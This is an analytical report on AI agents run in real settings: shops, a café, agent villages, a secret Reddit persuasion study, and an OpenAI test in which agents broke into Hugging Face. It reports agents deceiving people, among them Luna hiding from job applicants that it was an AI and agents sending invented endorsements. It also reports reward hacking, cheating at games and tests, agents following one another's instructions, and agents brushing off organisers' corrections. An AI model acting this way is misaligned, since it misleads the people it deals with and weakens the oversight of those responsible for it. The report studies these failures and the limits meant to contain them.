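Participants rated the deals on a scale from 1, unfair to one side, to 7, unfair to the other. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. The survey also asked people to rank the four sets of deals made for them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's deals and 11 Haiku's. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, and warns that the same could happen in a real market of agents.

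The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the disadvantage itself. With only 28 people in the survey, 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. The loss was also only about $15, spread over several small deals. Most participants had other things to compare, and only one set of trades would go ahead. Someone whose agent negotiated a lease would have more reason to check the price. The result supports the narrower point that customers can easily miss a small loss when they see only the finished deal.

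Anthropic sells both models and benefits if people believe the expensive one gets better deals. But it published its data and statistical methods, and it describes the study as a pilot with volunteers in a market that wasn't especially competitive. Nobody in the study was trying to trick an agent out of its owner's money.

### A shop with a three-year lease

Andon Labs had already seen many such tricks. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) called the company's agents "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves, and said none had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff. On 1 April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, with an agent called Luna as manager. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and is unrelated to the GPT-5.6 agent of the same name in the AI Village.

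Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave the agent Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It makes most of the daily decisions and follows the shop through security cameras, email and a telephone line, while people greet the customers and fill the shelves. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* notes that Andon Labs helped with harder tasks such as permits. The company is also the legal employer of everyone Luna hires, and their pay is guaranteed.

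The rent is $7,500 a month, and the shop had lost $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which retells a New York Times report. If Luna's budget pays the rent, it would account for $30,000 of the loss, or nearly half. Rent over the three-year lease comes to $270,000, far more than the $100,000 Luna started with. At the same rate of loss, the remaining $38,000 would last less than three months. Andon Labs still plans to continue for the full three years, so it must either expect a sharp improvement or be willing to add money.

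Thirteen days after the store opened, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing and that it had a book club and consignment deals with artists, but that novelty would bring people in only once. In September, a reporter from the local news site SFGate found no customers in the store, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Around the same time, Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to other people.

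### Working for Luna

Luna's employees describe a kind boss who forgets things. Entrepreneur reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including some at short notice that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Workers arrived late 27 times, and Luna told them not to worry. When one worker forgot her credit card and asked for a small advance on her wages, Luna offered to send the money by Venmo, where it had no account; Claudius had also once invented a Venmo account.

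Luna posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel and often messaged staff late at night and at weekends. According to Claw Times, which retells a report by NBC News, it also saw a worker using a phone during a quiet hour in still images from the security camera, and wrote stricter phone rules into the staff handbook. Petersson said this felt dystopian. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the Times that she had to "boss the boss" more than in a normal job.

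In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, then lost track of it. It had given the worker warnings and extra training but gone no further. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the worker go, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation, Stan reports. Luna thought a conversation with a person would be the best way to dismiss the worker, according to Pirate Wires.

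Some versions are more dramatic. In *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, the employee turns up for a shift and finds a message from Luna. The company's account is more credible because it is more detailed and gives its own agent less credit for the dismissal. Petersson told Business Insider that the lab would step in if Luna did something illegal or unethical, but that this dismissal was warranted and needed no intervention. Yet the lab had already intervened by asking the question. The episode shows that Luna would recommend a dismissal after somebody pointed it to the relevant rule, but not that it would have dismissed anyone unprompted. Months of inaction suggest it would not have.

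Petersson also said that the AI had not been more ruthless than a human boss, who would probably have acted much sooner. Both statements fit the record, though Luna seems to have been lenient largely because it forgot its policy. Enforcing a rule only after a reminder can be unfair to the staff who follow it. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, published on the local news site SFist, Barmann (2026) saw no clear purpose in the shop except marketing for Andon Labs, and conceded that his own article was helping with that marketing.

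### A café with nothing to eat

Andon Labs opened its second public business, Andon Café in Stockholm, in mid-April 2026. The company signed the lease and handed the space to an agent called Mona, according to a company post quoted in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini at first, arranged the electricity contract, food registration and permits, and hired two baristas, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Swedish authorities and businesses usually ask people to identify themselves with BankID, an app tied to a personal identity number. An agent can't get BankID, so Mona had to find ways around it.

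Mona was much worse at ordering food. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' description of Mona buying 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggesting that staff cook them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Too much bread arrived on some days and none on others. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. According to HK01's *AI當咖啡店老闆狂虧本 因「健忘」重複下單 兩萬資金燒剩五千*, Andon Labs said Mona placed duplicate orders because the earlier ones had dropped out of its context window. A list of recent orders in every prompt would probably have prevented many of these mistakes, though not the egg order.

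Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that by early May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Most of the early spending went on setup. ynet reports that under Gemini the café spent about $38,000 in total and took in about $9,000. This $29,000 loss exceeds the original budget, so Andon Labs must have added money unless the two reports count different costs.

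By June, Andon Labs had moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak thought the company wanted to see how differently the new model would manage the business, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). He got on reasonably well with it. When he asked for a proper sandwich fridge, Mona bought a cheaper cold plate. It did agree to stop having sandwiches made in advance after he explained that they spoiled before anyone bought them. It also booked an event for 150 people and failed to pass on the news.

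The new model spent less, but over the summer it cut too much. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese account of a visit in November, reports that Mona noticed pastries going to waste and stopped ordering all fresh food. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Rubel Ali, one of the baristas, said that groups came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

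The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more, even before coffee, rent and wages. The café had taken roughly $270 a day in its first three weeks, when it was new and in the news.

The café ran one model after the other, so the second inherited a shrinking budget and customers who had already tried the place. That makes it hard to conclude that Gemini overspends or that OpenAI's models cut too much. Project Deal avoided this problem by running its markets side by side. To do the same, Andon Labs would have needed at least two similar cafés open at the same time, and even then one café per model would be a small sample.

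### A village where people claimed their agents

Edge Esmeralda is a month-long temporary village in northern California, organised by the group Edge City, with talks, shared meals and health experiments. In June 2026, Edge City and the Cosmos Institute, which funds AI projects and runs fellowships, offered a personal agent to everyone staying for more than a day. Their project, Agent Village, is unrelated to Sage's AI Village, and each agent worked for one person instead of sharing a goal with the others.

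To get an agent, residents had to confirm their identity with a code, create a private bot on the messaging service Telegram and approve a second code. The agent could then read the village calendar, book places at events, answer questions and negotiate with other people's agents. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* counts 239 agents and 4,866 messages from residents, or about 20 per agent over the month. Most people began with practical questions about dinner, bicycles and which talks to attend. One resident said he had become addicted to asking the bot instead of reading the instructions.

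The agents also looked for people their owners might want to meet. Residents gave their agents 505 wishes, from finding a co-founder to selling a spare bottle of milk. Software from the company Index Network found 9,688 possible connections, and the agents negotiated over them, usually for no more than two messages. They showed people 572 of the suggestions, and 147 led to a conversation. That is about a quarter, which is not bad for introductions between strangers. But a conversation is a low bar, and the organisers' questions for next time include whether such introductions lead to useful relationships.

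Some failures came from single agents. One tester found the set-up smooth, then discovered that the agent had invented a summary of who they were. Other failures came from many agents doing their jobs at once. Together they used up the credit that paid for everyone's models. Four or five people messaged one attendee, Ivan Vendrov, after a single talk. Each may have had a good reason to write, but arranging the meetings became a chore. Cosmos Institute concludes that agents which serve their owners well can still cause trouble for a community.

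The most ambitious use of the agents was to allocate a $10,000 community fund. Through a system called Simocracy, residents created 82 personas, or Sims, with values and a style of speaking. In each of ten rounds, every participating Sim assessed the proposals and estimated how much extra good each additional sum would do, and a program combined the estimates to allocate $1,000. The money went to things such as 3D-printer filament, a sauna and a trauma-imaging study. The residents didn't confirm the final decisions before the system recorded them. One owner said their Sim had voted much as they would have, but another had to correct a vote.

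The organisers have no comparison group without agents, and residents of such a village are unusually keen on new technology. For the next version, the organisers propose comparing activities led by people, activities led by agents with human confirmation, and a mixture of the two.

### Who agreed to deal with an agent

The people on both sides of every trade in Project Deal had volunteered, but they had not agreed to the comparison between models, which Anthropic ran in secret. Nobody lost money through the secrecy, because the real market used Opus for everyone.

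At Edge Esmeralda, people chose to have an agent, and an introduction went ahead only if both people accepted it. Consent was weaker for the fund. Residents with a Sim had agreed to let it represent them, but not to the particular decisions it made, and most of the hundreds of people the money was meant for had no Sim.

Andon Labs' businesses dealt with many more people who had not agreed in advance. The café makes it clear to customers that an AI runs it, so those who dislike the idea can leave. Business Today (2026) describes a greeting that calls it the first café run by an AI, a wall telephone for talking to Mona and a screen showing its profits. In San Francisco, Luna chose not to tell some job applicants that it was an AI because it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the company's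 launch post. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, a worker at the shop says Luna revealed that it was an AI only towards the end of her telephone interview, which she found jarring. She could still have refused the job, but only after giving her time to the interview.

Suppliers and officials had no such choice. Mona applied to the Swedish police for permission to put tables outside, with its own sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*. When it made a mistake with an order, it sent suppliers several emails marked as urgent. The bakery at least had a paying customer, while the police only had an application to process. Willison, who had criticised the Village's Christmas emails on similar grounds, objected that the experiment took up the time of people outside it, and wanted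 a person to review actions that affect others.

No worker or official appears to have made a formal complaint. According to Petersson in Fortune (2026), the Swedish labour authority inspected the café, which passed. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) is an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents rather than a complaint, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, states that it doesn't represent its official views. The entry finds both that no direct harm has occurred and that the café has led to violations of labour rights, which is a contradiction. Karakaya, an associate professor at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, made a clearer criticism in HK01's report, asking whether anyone would care if an agent's decisions led to food poisoning, an unfair dismissal or biased hiring.

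## How the organisers justified and limited the exposure

Anthropic and Sage could have kept testing agents on simulated customers and invented charities, without taking up outsiders' time. Both have given good reasons for letting agents deal with real people, but those reasons are much weaker when applied to people who never agreed to take part.

### What a simulation leaves out

In its second report on Project Vend, Anthropic wrote that it is very hard to predict how agents will do in the real world, and that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far". The shop had exposed the company to a variety of unexpected situations.

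The shop's losses support the case for testing with real people. Customers asked for discounts, proposed a bet on the price of onions and forged papers from a board of directors, none of which could happen in the first Vending-Bench. The newer version includes some problems like these, so some of the lessons can now be learned without real people.

Simulated runs had already produced some of the strangest behaviour, though, so a model can go wrong in this way without dealing with real people. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a $2 daily fee to the FBI. Within two months of that paper, Claudius wrote to Anthropic's security team about a confusion it had created itself.

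The Anthropic staff and Wall Street Journal reporters who exposed the shop's weaknesses had chosen to talk to Claudius, and knowing that it was an AI system made them better at tricking it. In Project Deal, Anthropic compared Opus with Haiku using only two versions of the market in which nobody exchanged any goods. The volunteers had supplied real belongings and wishes, which were enough to measure a difference between the models.

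Sage learned from the Village's Christmas emails how badly strangers would take them, which no simulation could have shown. But the team could have got a fair idea by asking a few programmers whether they would like a thank-you letter from a language model.

### Goals that no benchmark sets

Tekofsky justifies the AI Village differently. Like Kokotajlo, she thinks benchmarks miss what a model does with an open-ended goal. She wanted to know how agents handle ambiguity, what they do when they get stuck, whether they make things up and how they affect one another.

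The Village has produced answers to all of these questions, including some that a test designer would probably not have thought to look for. In Asterisk, Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, describes what happened when the agents got a tool for asking people to do physical tasks. Claude Opus 4 suggested a work of art visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the agents had added time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a schedule covering 24 time zones. They called one another's ideas brilliant, and o3 started on a flowchart, but the plan became far too big to carry out.

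The organisers didn't need anyone outside to do anything for them to learn this. The same is true of a contest in which the agents built a video game together while a secret saboteur tried to slip in references to eggs. DeepSeek mistook the blank spaces in some badly indented code by GPT-5 for a coded message about eggs, and the group voted GPT-5 out.

Kozobarich also describes controlled experiments with similar results. The political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy. In another experiment, agents listened to other agents present false evidence and later adopted the false claims as memories, much as the Village's agents did with o3's contact list. Researchers can notice such behaviour in an open setting and then check it more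 reliably in an experiment with a comparison group, and neither requires writing to strangers.

Some goals need outsiders because success depends on what people freely choose to do, such as giving money, coming to a park or buying a T-shirt. The Village's agents found many of these people through public posts, which anyone could ignore. The organisers learned much less from cold emails. In the autumn only one charity gave a real answer, a refusal that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misread, and at Christmas the agents could cite one recipient who had confirmed being pleased. Sage's staff could have played the charity instead, as Andon Labs played Claudius's wholesaler, and the model would probably have misread their refusal too.

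### Letting the public watch

Sage also wants ordinary people to see what agents can do. Binksmith describes it as a charity that runs the Village to help the world make sense of AI, at a cost of about $10,000 a month. Tekofsky argues that agents able to use computers as reliably as people could eventually automate much computer work, so it is worth showing a broad audience how far off that is.

Sage has been more open than the other organisers. Viewers can read the agents' chat, notes and summaries of their reasoning, and Sage has given researchers more than a year of transcripts. Willison could therefore reconstruct the email to Rob Pike minute by minute. Nobody could do the same for Claudius's decisions, because Anthropic published only a selection of them.

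Nobody has measured whether watching the agents gives viewers a more accurate picture of AI. Some people who saw the email to Pike thought that Anthropic had sent it. The agents also produce far more than anyone can read, so viewers depend on highlights, and the strangest moments make the best ones.

Publishing everything also exposes the people the agents write to. Willison blacked out the recipients' email addresses before quoting the transcripts, so the Village's page had apparently included them. According to a notice at the foot of the email Pike received, the Village publishes conversations with the agent by default, so even a reply asking the agent to stop would have been made public.

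### What an existence proof can justify

Tekofsky calls the events in the Village existence proofs, concrete examples of what current agents can do when given a lot of autonomy. She says they are not controlled measurements and that another run might have turned out entirely differently. The Village had only one copy of each model, and she points out that weaker agents sometimes distracted stronger ones. The agents also had to work by clicking on a screen, which the early models did poorly. An agent that could send an email with a single command might struggle with the buttons in Gmail.

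Her review still claims that Claude agents led on nearly every goal, that Gemini agents tend to catastrophise, and that Opus 4.5 works at nearly double the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The evidence for the last claim comes from one copy of each model, with 15 chess matches and 18 museum exhibits for Opus 4.5 against 8 of each for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's lead is better supported because it lasted through most of 16 goals, although the same copies carried their notes from one goal to the next.

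The claims about character are the weakest. Suppose each copy of a model had a 5% chance of falling into a spiral like Gemini 2.5 Pro's during the merchandise contest. With 19 models in the Village, the chance that at least one copy would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. A vivid episode in one copy may therefore be an uncommon accident and weak evidence about the model. Only running more copies could show whether the behaviour is typical of it.

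The number of strangers an organiser needs to involve also depends on what the experiment is meant to show. One false email about Heifer International was enough to show that a Claude agent could invent an endorsement. The agents' gradual drift from the facts only became visible over five to ten emails each, which was a reason to let them send that many. Hundreds of emails might have helped to estimate how often agents lie or exaggerate, but the Village ran only one copy of each model and was not designed to estimate that.

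### The limits, by kind

No organiser gave its agents complete freedom. The table sorts the limits by kind.

| Kind of limit | Project Vend | AI Village | Other experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | No real email in the first phase, no payment interface in the second | No bank account or Google password | Alpha Arena: no news or web search |
| Human approval | Purchases in the second phase | Messages to people, from April 2026 | Andon Market: people reviewed Luna's proposed dismissal |
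| Written instruction | Check price and delivery time before quoting, from the second phase | No unsolicited email, from 26 December 2025 | Project Deal: the owner's prices and wishes |
| Restricted set of people | Anthropic staff, then the Journal's reporters | Viewers out of the chat from summer 2025 | Project Deal: 69 volunteers |
| Capped sum | $1,000 to start, $80 an order at the Journal | No money | Alpha Arena: $10,000 a model |
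| Notice that the sender is an AI system | Customers already knew | At the foot of the Christmas email to Pike | Andon Café: a greeting to customers |
| Monitoring | Staff stepped in on bad deals | Public stream and transcripts | Alpha Arena: public trading accounts |

Anthropic and Andon Labs set several of Claudius's limits from the start and added others after the shop lost money. Outsiders had little cause to complain, because Claudius's email tool couldn't reach them in the first phase. Sage's initial limits protected its accounts, but the AI Village's agents could email anyone from the first day.

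Tekofsky lists four occasions in 2025 when the team found that the agents needed new guardrails. When the agents ran their own study of people, the organisers stepped in over false promises before the main recruitment. The team discovered the other three problems afterwards: the invented claims in the autumn emails, the Christmas spam, and a chess tournament in which the only wins by checkmate came from agents that let the chess program Stockfish choose their moves. Sage forbade unsolicited email only after the complaints at Christmas.

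Withholding an ability is the strongest kind of limit, because an agent can't forget the limit or be talked out of it by a customer. It fails when the agent can get the same ability another way. If Sage closed the agents' Gmail, for example, they could use a free webmail account instead. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests also used live internet access, which makes it hard to list every such route in advance.

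Human approval works as a limit only if the approver wants the limit to hold, and the Journal's newsroom perhaps did not. It is also a weak check when the approver prompted the request, as Andon Labs did when Luna dismissed an employee. Approving requests takes the organisers' time, so they have a reason to require it as rarely as they can.

Written instructions don't reliably limit an agent, because it weighs them against everything else in its context window. Kozobarich describes how a technical fault led the other agents to vote Claude Code out of the egg game. When an organiser explained that the fault was real, the agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one wrote in its notes that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Another time, the organisers told the agents that a document they were hunting for did not exist, and the agents took this as an attempt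 to make them doubt their own memories. A model can also overdo an instruction, as the GPT-5.6 agents did with the limits on outreach.

Choosing who takes part protects consent better than any other limit, but it makes the group less typical. The restriction can also apply to contact in only one direction, as when Sage closed the Village's chat to viewers but let the agents keep their email.

A budget limits the organiser's losses only if something stops the spending when the money runs out. Claudius ended its time at the Journal in debt, and the lease on Andon Market costs more than Luna's whole budget. A budget also doesn't protect strangers from unwanted emails, because agents can send them for almost nothing.

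**AI notices.** A notice discloses that the sender is an AI. Readers see it only after opening the message, so it doesn't save them any time. It also doesn't ensure that the rest of the message is accurate. A notice would not have corrected the Village emails that falsely claimed Heifer was using the benefits screener to check more than 100 million people.

The organisers can't monitor everything the agents do. By the time Kozobarich wrote, 27 agents were running for eight hours a day, or 1,080 agent-hours in a five-day week. Someone watching one agent at a time for 40 hours would see less than 4% of that. Public viewing didn't fill the gap at Christmas. Opus reported on a public website that it had typed Pike's address, and nobody stopped it before it reported sending the email about six minutes later.

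### Who counts as a human subject

Universities have long had a procedure for deciding whether researchers may involve people in their studies. In the United States it is based on the Common Rule, which covers research that federal departments carry out, fund or regulate (Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). Researchers covered by the rule generally need approval from an institutional review board before they start, although some kinds of study are exempt.

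The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A living person is a human subject if an investigator gets information about them by intervening or interacting with them, then uses or studies that information. Communication counts as interaction. A living person is also a human subject if the investigator obtains or uses private information that could identify them.

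The 39 people who answered the Village agents' survey about trust in AI clearly fit this description, since the study was about their opinions. So do the volunteers in Project Deal, whom Anthropic surveyed about their satisfaction after secretly giving some of them a weaker model.

It is harder to decide whether the rule covers Pike. Sage was studying its agents, and the rule concerns people about whom an investigator gathers information. But Binksmith had made the recipients' appreciation the test of success, so their reactions were part of the result. The rule doesn't mention agents, and an agent wrote the email, but a review board could reasonably treat the agent as the investigator's instrument, like a program that sends out questionnaires.

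It is also unclear whether the Village counts as research. Tekofsky's advice to be cautious about generalising suggests that it doesn't, but Sage draws conclusions about how quickly agents are improving and shares its data with academics. It would be odd if an organiser could avoid review by designing a less informative study.

The rule probably doesn't bind the organisers in any case. It applies to private bodies such as Sage, Anthropic and Andon Labs only if a federal department supports or regulates the work. State or foreign laws may add protections. The rule's definition of research also leaves out journalism that focuses directly on the people it describes, an exclusion that probably covers much of Ratliff's work with HurumoAI for his podcast.

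Even a board with authority over the Christmas emails might have allowed them. Under the rule, a risk is minimal if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life, and unwanted email is part of daily life. But a board would have had to ask before the week began whom the agents might contact, which Sage worked out afterwards.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

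A University of Zurich study shows how little an ethics review can achieve when researchers are free to ignore it. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers used language models to write the arguments and posted them from ordinary-looking accounts. They made more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

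The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Another model read people's posting histories to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the arguments could suit them. The researchers had not asked these users for consent, but they told the model in its prompt that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt.

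The researchers defended the study in a note reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They said they had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was harmless. They argued that telling people that AI wrote the comments would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They apologised for breaking it.

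The researchers took Anthropic's point about simulations much further, since they wanted to know how people respond when they have no idea they are in a test. They reported that the AI system was three to six times as successful as humans at changing people's minds. But the study mixed AI-written argument with invented life stories, which people can also use to mislead others, so it can't show how persuasive the system would have been if it had told the truth about itself.

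The forum's moderators pointed to a less intrusive method that OpenAI had used. It tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of discussions from the same forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. That method can't show how a live conversation would go. The moderators also said they were happy to help researchers who asked first, and listed studies in which the forum had taken part.

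The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan beforehand as one of four studies, of which it was the only one with AI bots, according to Swissinfo. The committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The researchers broke the forum's rules and told the participants nothing. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are recommendations and not legally binding.

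The university at first gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal, and said suppressing the findings would be out of proportion to their importance. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the committee said it planned to review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments begin. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen.

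The Zurich researchers had an ethics committee's advice and a person reading every message, neither of which the Village had at Christmas. However, the email to Pike was honestly labelled as coming from an AI, and the Reddit comments were not. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, gave the researchers some credit for the checking but condemned the comments as unrequested and undisclosed. Someone checking only for harm could approve a moving story told by an invented rape survivor.

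Binksmith's test for outreach is whether the message gives its recipient substantial value, and that might not catch this either. People on the forum had asked for arguments against their views, and a good argument has value even if its sender lies about who they are. An approver would also have to ask whether what the message says about its sender is true.

Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, raised a possible harm to the forum as a whole. She asked whether people there would still trust that they were talking to one another, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Binksmith's estimate that the Christmas emails wasted little time leaves out this kind of harm, though a labelled email damages trust much less than a thousand comments under false identities.

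### Could the Village have predicted the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The AI Village's team responded by comparing the two projects and claimed that people could have predicted many of the dynamics in the report from observations of the Village. If this is right, it is a strong reason to run such a project.

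| | AI Village | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 27, each a different model | About 1,200 copies of two models |
| Internet access | Yes | None provided |
| Group chat | Yes | None provided |
| Cybersecurity safeguards | Always on | Sometimes on |
| Reward for success | None | A grader scored the work |
| Way to reach the organisers | A helpdesk address in every prompt | None |

The team looks for 14 features of the breach in the Village and finds several. Agents appoint themselves leader, especially DeepSeek-V3.2. When the organisers asked for an election in January 2026, the GPT agents started running its infrastructure. Agents also accept instructions from one another for no clear reason and interfere with one another's code.

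The team reports that it found no match for four of the 14 or had no way of checking. It has not studied how agents respond to time pressure, and it can't track the unplanned cooperation that OpenAI saw because the Village's agents cooperate openly. It has not seen agents abandon a goal to serve the group's interests or turn to desperate measures when a task was impossible.

The last gap matters most because impossible tasks were a large part of what went wrong at OpenAI. The company thinks the main cause was reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. In the Village, GPT-5.5 has cheated at Wordle and o3 has cheated on a personality test, but both are far less serious than breaking into a company.

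The team suggests that its agents stay calmer because nobody rewards or selects them for success, and they probably know it. This is plausible and testable, but the Village also differed from OpenAI's test in scale, safeguards and the helpdesk, any of which might explain the difference. The team adds that none of its agents stepped out of bounds when asked to reduce global poverty. But Tekofsky's own review counts the false claims that agents sent to charities while pursuing that goal among the year's failures of oversight.

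A small experiment could miss rare dangerous behaviour simply because it has few agents. If one agent in 500 were inclined to do something dangerous, a group of 27 would have about a 5% chance of including one, while a group of 1,200 would have about a 91% chance. This calculation assumes the agents act independently, but OpenAI's agents influenced one another, so one agent's bad example could also spread to others.

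The same model could also look different in the two settings. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved. In the Village, Sol tends to boss the others about less than any other agent does. Someone who had watched it there would not have expected it to be part of a group that organised itself around a leader, although the leader may have been a copy of OpenAI's other, unreleased model.

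The most practical difference is that the Village's agents have a helpdesk address in their prompt. OpenAI's agents had no way of asking the researchers for help, and were wary of contacting people in case it counted as social engineering (manipulating people to get round security). Including an address is sensible and takes little effort. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to the helpdesk during the merchandise contest and then ignored the reply, and Sage has never run the Village without the address to test its effect.

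The team admits that it had the benefit of hindsight and picked out the observations that fitted the breach. With more than a year of transcripts to search, it could probably have found a precedent for almost anything. It cites no forecast of its own from before July. Six months earlier, Tekofsky had said how hard it is to predict the severity of a failure, and the breach's severity was what alarmed people. The team's more modest claim, that it was less surprised than most people, is easier to believe.

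The Village's openness is a better argument for it than its ability to predict. After OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible for the breach, Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called for far more detail, and John Schulman, one of its co-founders, asked for a detailed transcript. They waited another five weeks for the company's report. In the Village's case, Willison was quoting the transcript of Opus's email to Pike the day after Opus sent it.
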